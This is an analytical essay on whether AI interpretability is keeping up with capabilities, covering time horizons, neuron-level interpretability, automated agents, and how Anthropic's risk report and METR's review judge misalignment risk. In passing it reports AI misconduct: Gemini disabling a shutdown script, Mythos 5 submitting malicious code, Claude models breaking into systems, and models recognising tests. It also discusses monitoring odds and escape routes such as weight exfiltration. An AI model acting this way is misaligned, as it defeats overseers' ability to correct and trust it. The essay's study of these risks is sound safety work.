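The November update included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch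 expects of an employee.

OpenAI and Google have released data on how well their models do the work that their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares these data with the horizons predicted by converting each model's ECI score into METR's units. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available anywhere on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure is therefore about 12 minutes.

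Part of this difference may come from the 80% threshold. Critics of Naam have raised the problem of impossible tasks. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the jobs that staff hand over. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, a model would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Based on GPT-5's curve, its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, with no change in its ability. If a fifth of the jobs were impossible, GPT-5 would have no 80% horizon.

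Naam's comparison also uses horizons converted from ECI scores, not horizons that METR measured. The comparison is a better objection to people who read the trend as a forecast about whole jobs, which METR itself warns against. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Four months at one company can't settle the matter. If the pattern holds, though, even the growth rate will not carry over from benchmarks to ordinary work.

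Even after accounting for all of this, capabilities are growing fast on well-specified tasks that a program can check. In a summary of its tests before release, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. But a horizon is not a reliable measure of ability at real work, and may overstate it by a factor of ten or more.

### Understanding, by date

The table lists the largest or most capable system that researchers have understood at each of the four grades. In every row but the last, they understood a goal or a plan. The last row lists a network that only compares two numbers, because researchers have not fully explained any of the agents described so far. The last column gives the horizons of leading models at the time.

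| Grade | System | When | Leading models' horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Maze agent, 3.5 million parameters: most choices between cheese and corner | 2023 | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| Location | Claude 3.5 Haiku: the word it plans to rhyme with | 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes (o3, April) to 4 hours 49 minutes (Opus 4.5, December) |
| Redirection | Claude 3.5 Haiku: the same planned word | 2025 | As above |
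| Explanation, in large part | Sokoban agent, just over 1 million parameters | 2025 | As above |
| Explanation, in full | ARC's network for comparing two numbers, 10 parameters | January 2026 | 4 hours 49 minutes (Opus 4.5) |

None of these systems was at the frontier when researchers studied it. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closest, but it was a small model, and a planned rhyme is a very modest goal. The systems that meet stricter standards of explanation are much smaller. Prediction is the grade that requires the least knowledge of a network's insides, yet its best example is an old maze agent, because that agent had only two plausible goals. Nobody has an equally short list of plausible goals for a language model.

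Several of these entries depend on judgement. Someone who thinks a planned word is too slight to count as a goal could replace Haiku with GPT-OSS-20B, in which a probe located the goal square on a text grid, but then the entry for redirection would be weaker. The table would change far more if it included representations of things other than goals. Anthropic found and suppressed a representation of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of its day. By that standard, researchers have already achieved location and redirection in a frontier model.

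### Four measures, four pictures

Measured by the size of the largest network that researchers have fully explained, understanding has barely started. ARC's largest has 10 parameters, or 32 if one accepts its less confident claim about the next network up. GPT-OSS-20B, which is not a frontier model, has about two billion times as many parameters as the 10-parameter network.

The share of a network's parts that researchers can read does not change steadily with the network's size. ARC found formulas for 5 of the 16 neurons in its 432-parameter network, while Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret 75 of the 96 channels in a Sokoban network more than two thousand times larger. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, Anthropic found over 30 million features but believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the share about 3% at most.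 The share evidently depends on a network's organisation as well as its size, and researchers who can read a part cannot necessarily explain its role.

Audit results look more encouraging. Three of four teams found the objective that researchers had planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and an AI auditor using the best tool in *AuditBench* identified a hidden behaviour in 58% of its runs. But these rates depend on how the researchers hid the behaviour and how many guesses they allowed, so a lower success rate in a later audit might only mean that the audit was harder.

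One can choose a measure on which understanding grows faster than capability. Researchers located the cheese in a network of 3.5 million parameters in 2023 and the goal square in one of about 20 billion in 2026, so the size of the largest such network grew nearly 6,000-fold. Over a similar period, the longest time horizon grew 180-fold, from 4 minutes to about 12 hours. This does not show that understanding is growing 30 times as fast as capability, because a probe that finds a square on a grid is as shallow an achievement in a large network as in a small one. But the calculation is no worse than one that compares ten parameters with twelve hours and concludes that understanding is far behind.

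### Why the two have no common unit

Task performance is a natural measure of capability. Researchers can give the same task to a person, GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, and score all three with a program. Understanding, by contrast, always concerns a particular system and a particular question about it, such as which square the agent is heading for or why it attacked. An answer about one model may be useless for the next. For example, the maze agent and the Heist agent had similar networks but stored their targets differently.

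The four grades also have no fixed distance between them. Location comes before redirection, but nobody can say whether moving from one to the other is a bigger step than moving from a small model to a large one. Counting parameters doesn't solve this, because ten tangled neurons can be harder to explain than a million weights that repeat one pattern. The capability scales have problems too, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows.

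Comparing understanding with capabilities in a single unit would require measuring both on the same tasks. For example, researchers could run a model on tasks graded by how long they take people, with opportunities for the model to pursue something other than what it was instructed to do. A second group, given the model's weights and a fixed amount of time, would predict what the model does in each task before seeing any results. The length of the longest tasks they could predict correctly with a stated probability would be an "understanding horizon", in hours, to compare with the model's time horizon.

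The forecasters would need to beat a comparison group who could only observe and question the model, or the score would measure knowledge of its behavior instead of its internal workings. They would also need cases in which the model's possible goals lead to different actions, since otherwise "it will do the task" would nearly always be right. Someone would also have to repeat the exercise on each new frontier model, with the same budget and standard, because estimating a growth rate for understanding, to compare with a doubling time of 3.6 months, requires a series of results.

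ARC's contest between mechanistic estimates and sampling comes close to this, because it compares explanations by their accuracy for a given amount of computation. But it gives no score for systems too large to explain, which currently include any that could write a working program.

### The case that understanding is falling behind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of the case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He writes that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would also bet strongly that within five to ten years there will be a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that finds problems in even very advanced models. If both guesses are right, the scan will arrive between 2030 and 2035, several years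 too late. Anthropic set itself an earlier and looser target, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The essay's evidence shows mainly that researchers have a long way to go. Besides the 30 million features out of perhaps a billion, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions. But the essay also reports recent progress. By Amodei's account, nobody could trace a model's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it a year earlier, and several teams had since found a planted flaw in a model, some of them with interpretability tools. These are reasons to think that understanding was speeding up. Amodei's worry that it won't come in time rests more on a forecast of AI progress than on any measurement of interpretability. He also had an interest in the subject, since Anthropic hoped to turn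 interpretability into a commercial advantage.

By late 2026, the published audits were well short of the 2027 target. One tool found planted behaviours in 58% of runs, which is too low to count as reliable detection. The tool did not use the model's internals, so even that result was not due to interpretability.

*A narrowing window to understand AI*, the title of a June 2026 *Science* article by Horvitz and West, describes a different problem from a widening gap between understanding and capabilities. Researchers' tools could improve every year while their opportunities to understand models shrank, because models had learned to recognise tests or their written reasoning no longer revealed what they intended. There is some evidence of this, since GPT-6 Astra recognised the institute's simulations far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did. That makes behaviour less informative, but it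 does not directly measure how well anyone understands what happens inside either model.

### A widening gap or a wide one

Barez and colleagues expect that the interpretability gap may widen as models grow. Whether it does depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose that researchers always manage to understand models once they are a year old, and that horizons grow tenfold a year.

| | Newest model's horizon | Best understood model's horizon | Difference | Ratio | Delay |
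|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 10 hours | 1 hour | 9 hours | 10 | 1 year |
| Next year | 100 hours | 10 hours | 90 hours | 10 | 1 year |

The gap grows tenfold in hours but stays the same as a ratio or a delay. If capabilities start growing faster, a constant delay also becomes a larger ratio. A model one year behind the newest one has a horizon 3.3 times shorter at the old doubling time of 210 days, and 10 times shorter at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Interpretability researchers would then be falling behind as measured by the ratio, even though they had not slowed down.

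The delay is probably the most useful of these for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because it determines whether an explanation will be ready in time for the decision. Known delays range from months for a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku to six years for the plans of a Sokoban network. These examples don't form a trend, since they involve different standards and researchers chose each system partly because they thought they could make progress on it.

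The gap between capabilities and understanding is very likely widening if understanding means complete explanations, since frontier models keep improving while ARC still hasn't got past a model with 432 parameters. Researchers have gone from finding and redirecting particular representations in maze agents to doing so in commercial language models within a few years. For that kind of understanding, the evidence fits a large but stable gap about as well as a growing one.

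## Can interpretability catch up?

To understand a model before its successor arrives, researchers need either less to explain or faster ways to explain it. Nick Cammarata argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they can have both. Cammarata, who used to study neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, challenges the reason most researchers gave up on reading neurons directly.

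### Why neurons looked unreadable

One neuron in an early image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. If most neurons are polysemantic, researchers learn little from knowing which ones are active.

The leading explanation was superposition. A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons, so it cannot give each feature a neuron of its own. It can instead give each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but a third fits if the network tolerates some interference:

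A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. When only A is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each come out at half their true strength. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons has vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another than it has neurons.

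In this example, the first neuron responds to all three features. Many other arrangements would have worked equally well, so B and C can share a neuron even if they have nothing in common. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to try to recover A, B and C from such mixtures.

However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. For example, a network with two neurons and only two features might represent the features with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

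### Cammarata's alternative

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. Their example introduced many researchers to superposition. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, he also thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have.

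InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. Superposition would lead one to expect more mixtures of unrelated concepts in the smaller versions, because they have fewer neurons.

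Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each related to something it already detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

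An inventive observer can find a link between almost any two things, so explanations of this kind need a control. Researchers could randomly pair jobs from different neurons and measure how often a judge finds an equally convincing link. Tracking how neurons develop is a partial safeguard, because it can show whether one job grew out of another.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's best-known figure concerns Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. In models of this type, a neuron computes

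a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds *a* × *w* to the model's running state. Here *x* is the list of activations entering the layer, *g*, *u* and *w* are lists of weights belonging to the neuron, and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. Because *u* · *x* can be negative, so can *a*. A positive activation pushes the model's state along *w* and a negative one pushes it the opposite way, so Cammarata treats the two sides, or poles, as separate units.

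From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

| | 2023 project | 2026 audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
| **Unit** | Whole neuron | Each pole |
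| **Criterion** | A short description predicts the neuron's activations well | The pole has one main job |
| **Result** | About 1.7% | About 90% |

The increase therefore reflects a different question as well as newer models and better tools. A neuron with one job on each pole may still have two unrelated jobs. If the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single main job on both poles. A pole with one recognisable job can also be hard to predict if its activation depends on details that a short description leaves out. To measure the real improvement, researchers would have to apply the same criterion to both models.

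Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so how many functions it has depends on how weak an activation one counts. His tool sometimes made neurons look worse than they were because it examined only the preceding text. It missed, for example, that the *Titanic* neuron often predicted the word "boat". Counting only strong activations, he thinks closer to 97% of neurons are free of arbitrary mixtures, but he has examined only small samples this closely.

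### How other researchers responded

According to Newsroom America, Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because ARC wants to be able to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, and labelling neurons does little towards that. ARC has not managed this even for its network of 432 parameters. Hilton's figure is probably best read as a judgement of how much remains to be done, since there is no agreed way to measure it.

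Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership.

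Other groups have supported parts of the argument. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Stanford and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, compared neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a model's computation can be described just as sparsely with neurons, and traces circuits through them. This weakens the case for training a sparse autoencoder before studying a model, but even a circuit with few neurons can include some that nobody can interpret.

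Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's state as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it added the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not include the name. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. That is encouraging, although a label such as "adds John" would not identify which John.

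### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

Suppose researchers had an accurate label for every neuron in Mythos 5. Before it submitted malicious code to a real project in July 2026, they might have seen neurons active for "real person", "simulation" and "finish the task". But they could not have told from the labels which of these determined what the model did, because that depends on the weights between neurons and on the attention mechanism, which is not made of such neurons.

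A system may also pursue a goal that no single neuron represents. The maze agent could reach the top-right corner through a general preference for moving up and right, without representing the corner anywhere. In Leela, the chess network, researchers could read the winning move from an earlier layer, but later layers overrode it.

Even with perfect labels, an investigator would have many neurons to follow. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks, the model's loss, or average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

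A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested needed 12% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count included a block that handles every token.

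A set of 286,000 neurons contains about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs will have little to do with each other, but researchers have to find the ones that matter. More encouragingly, the largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only 20 times as many neurons per token.

Average loss is a poor guide to hidden goals. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000 would barely affect the average, so the activations behind it could be among those the researchers switched off. The choice of text matters for the same reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing Goodfire's methods on malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Explanations should then predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

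Readable neurons can still help with some practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted by further training, partly because the auditor could compare each neuron before and after that training. This comparison would be harder for a goal that formed gradually during the main training run, when much else was changing too.

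### Agents that study networks

AI agents now do much of the work of labelling neurons. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model given only a neuron's description distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

This accuracy is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and a judge wrongly predicts that it will be active in 5% of the others. The judge would raise about 50 false alarms for each passage that activated the neuron.

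The other tests were harder. The researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its missing activations with ones the judge guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such replacements could repair at best. Models also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely matched an accidental pattern in the collection would probably fail that test.

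*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* is more informative about explaining an agent, which requires more than labelling its parts. Du and Chung gave six AI agents the Sokoban network in which Bush and colleagues had found plans, and asked them whether the network formed internal plans and how these guided its behaviour. The agents ran on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and worked without internet access in a shared environment called Station, where they chose their own experiments and could read each other's papers. A supervising agent held them to their proposals, and the system periodically made them reconsider whether their work was worthwhile.

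The researchers had divided the original findings into 11 parts. On average the agents recovered 8.33 of them, or 75.8%, compared with 6.1% to 19.2% for two other research systems. Without the supervisor and the periodic reviews, the figure fell to 57.9%. The agents were good at training probes but weaker at showing that the plans caused the network's moves. They also missed the finding that the network plans from both ends.

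The agents recovered much of the planning result, including evidence that the network represents its future actions, but less of the explanation. The original paper appeared in 2025, so the agents' underlying models may have been trained on text about it. Recall alone probably doesn't explain the score, because the rival systems used some of the same models and recovered far less. The agents also had a hint that an investigator of an unknown goal would lack, because the question suggested looking for plans. On another task, which required them to train the networks as well as study them, they recovered only 41.9% of the findings.

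### Will the checking keep up?

These results support a hopeful argument. If better models make better researchers, the same advances that make models harder to understand will also speed up interpretability research. Cammarata expects agents to test explanations on a scale that people could not.

How much AI agents can speed up interpretability research depends on the steps they cannot yet take over. Suppose a study takes ten weeks, of which people spend two checking the results. If agents did the other eight weeks' work in a day, the study would still take a little over two weeks. Even better agents could not make it more than five times faster unless the checking also sped up.

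Some of the checking is easy to automate. A program can test whether a description predicts a neuron's activations, or whether an edit changes a Sokoban agent's route. Judging whether an explanation is important, or whether it leaves out the case that matters, is harder to automate. Du and Chung point out that a list of every weight in a circuit describes it accurately but has much less scientific value than an insight into how the circuit works. Their agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers found uninteresting. When models designed AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful.

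An automatic score can also become a target. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's change of strategy, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. Agents that produce thousands of explanations to raise such a score would add little to what researchers know about goals.

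Automation therefore seems likely to speed up locating the relevant parts of a model first, because agents can already propose and test many labels for them. Whether it speeds up full explanation as much depends on whether researchers can find automated checks that an incomplete explanation would fail.

### Two teams change direction

During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full reverse engineering as its main aim. Nanda and colleagues call the new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

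The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations with few features. In hindsight, the researchers could not say how much a given improvement in that score mattered. They learned more from testing whether autoencoders were useful. They had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

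Simple methods did well by comparison. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested, autoencoders did no better than a steering vector. The DeepMind team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its chain of thought, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence giving shutdown priority. Gemini then always complied, so the team didn't need to study the model's internals.

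Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

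Lindsey's reasons have more to do with Anthropic's needs than with disappointment. Anthropic has to investigate incidents such as Mythos 5's attack, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking". Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

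Neither team claims to have shown that full reverse engineering is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule out success with more time, and they want some researchers to continue. But a complete explanation of a frontier model is now less likely to arrive soon, if only because two prominent teams no longer make it their main aim.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the new approach selects for the wrong work. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than the methods pragmatic researchers compare them with, which don't look inside. Only work that wins this comparison survives, and it may not be the work that produces understanding. Another critic, commenting on the DeepMind post, argues that major scientific breakthroughs rarely come from people who first worked out how they would be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted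 what their theories would change.

DeepMind's researchers accept that undirected work may lead to bigger discoveries, but they think there is already too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. They recommend checking for signs of progress every couple of weeks. They also argue that a measurable task can test understanding, as when auditors try to discover a goal planted in a model.

The Sokoban research is a good argument for letting slow work continue. Once Taufeeque and colleagues understood how the network builds plans, they discovered that it favours the route it finishes planning first, which few people would otherwise have thought to test. But DeepMind's team holds studies of such small systems to a higher standard because their results may not carry over to frontier models. So far, nobody has explained a language model's goal in comparable detail.

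### Can a huge model have a short explanation?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that more time would help. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he argues that researchers want a detailed account of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so explaining the model in a paragraph would mean compressing it by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, Hendrycks suggests, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

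Any shorter account has to leave something out, and he expects it to omit the unusual cases, which are often where the dangers lie. He compares interpretability to meteorology, in which nobody forecasts the weather by tracking molecules. He would rather researchers find and edit broad patterns of activity, such as those associated with honesty, without explaining every mechanism beneath them.

One reply is that researchers can identify a model's goals without explaining the whole model. Much of a language model's terabytes presumably stores facts and vocabulary that have little to do with its goals. Researchers summed up the CoinRun agent's behaviour as "moving right" without describing most of its network. But the example also illustrates Hendrycks's worry, because the agent may have been slightly attracted to coins too, which "moving right" leaves out.

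In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) draws the opposite lesson from other sciences, that the difficulty of explaining complex systems is a reason to look for better methods. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. ARC's approach avoids Hendrycks's problem in a different way, because its explanations are meant for an algorithm rather than a person to use.

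Hendrycks also cites the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

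Agents can reduce the months of labour, so the record on that point may be out of date. The BERT result is still a serious warning about neuron labels, since a faster method can produce misleading labels faster. The pragmatic teams already use the kind of editing that Hendrycks favours. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether it is enough to locate and redirect a model's goals without being able to explain them.

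### When understanding improves the models

Interpretability can also help developers build more capable models. Potts gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of looking inside image networks to design one of the best classifiers of its time. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, contributed to the design of newer architectures. Studies of how models represent word order led to methods that helped models handle much longer texts.

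Experiments on goals and plans have had similar side effects. Luo and colleagues' edit helped language models solve more grids, and strengthening a few kernels let the Sokoban network solve much larger puzzles.

Nobody has measured how much of the recent growth in capabilities comes from interpretability. Potts acknowledges that interpretability does not appear prominent in the field's main achievements, but argues that all major innovations depend on careful analysis of how networks learn and behave. Such analysis is much broader than the research described here, and would have continued without most of that research. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, capabilities work has also helped interpretability, because changes that developers made to help networks learn unintentionally made their neurons easier to read.

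A discovery that helps both interpretability researchers and AI developers could still leave the researchers further behind. Suppose researchers need 12 months to understand a model and developers release a new one every six months, so two more models come out in the meantime. If the discovery saves each group one month, researchers will finish in 11 months while new models arrive every five. Their understanding will then be 2.2 models out of date instead of two.

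## How can safety be judged while goals are poorly understood?

Developers release new models faster than researchers can explain the old ones, so they have to judge whether a model is safe without knowing much about what it aims for. The case for distrusting those judgements runs as follows:

1. Tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet in use.
2. Models with different goals can pass the same tests.
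3. The more capable a model is, the more damage it can do if its developers are wrong about its goal.
4. So unless developers have some other evidence, passing the same tests justifies less confidence in a more capable model.

A model whose goal nobody understands might still be harmless, but its developers could not know that.

### Do the premises hold?

Tests cannot cover every situation a model will meet. *The perilous state of frontier AI* points out that evaluators run models in predefined environments, while real use exposes them to an unbounded range of situations, including deliberate attacks. Even a model that has passed many tests without a failure may fail in use. If a model behaves well in *n* tests chosen at random from real use, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in 1,000, and a model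 that makes a million decisions a day would then fail about 1,000 times a day. Real tests are not a random sample of use, so they give less assurance than this calculation does.

CoinRun showed that the second premise can be true, but not how often it matters. Two goals are equally safe if they lead to different actions only in situations the model never meets. Developers also know how they trained the model, which makes some goals less plausible than others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models trained in similar ways. It also draws on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, or to pursue things their developers did not want. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the misalignment in these models was obvious. Both points assume that severe misalignment would show in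 a model's behaviour, which is least certain for models that recognise tests.

The same conduct can also support different accounts of a model's goal. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during testing, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

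The third premise should be qualified, because damage depends on a model's access as well as its ability. A very capable model in a sealed environment can do less harm than a weaker one with an administrator's password. In practice, though, developers give their most capable models more to do. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model to write software and generate training data. If the potential damage grows a hundredfold, keeping the expected harm constant requires a failure rate 100 times lower. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is that low takes 100 times as many clean tests.

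The argument is therefore fairly strong as far as testing goes, and most of the disagreement is about whether developers have other evidence.

### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable unreleased model. It considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying its own weights to outside computers. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

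Anthropic's argument divides misalignment into three kinds. The first is misalignment Anthropic has already seen, and it considers the expected harm from this low. The second is severe misalignment that would appear across most situations, which it considers very unlikely. The third is severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations. This kind is harder to rule out, so for it Anthropic relies more on the difficulty of causing a catastrophe and on its chances of stopping one.

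Much of this depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check them. If the claim is true, finding no sign of a hidden goal is good evidence that there isn't one, but much of the reassuring evidence would lose its value at once if the claim were false.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had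 withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had used similar grounds before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also gave weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident. After July 2026, Anthropic's models in general no longer had a record free of major incidents.

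### Why limited capability is a temporary ground

If researchers judge a model safe because of what it cannot do, they have to repeat the assessment for each new model, whereas a judgement based on the model's goal might carry over to a more capable model with the same goal.

It can also fail suddenly. Part of Anthropic's case is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. If a plot has eight independent steps, a model that manages each step half the time will complete the plot 0.4% of the time. If steady progress raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the plot 43% of the time, about a hundred times as often.

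Monitoring also depends on models having limited capability. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, many of them visible to monitors, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. If monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, they will miss all of 20 independent attempts only about 1% of the time. But a more capable model might need only one attempt, which monitors would miss 80% of the time.

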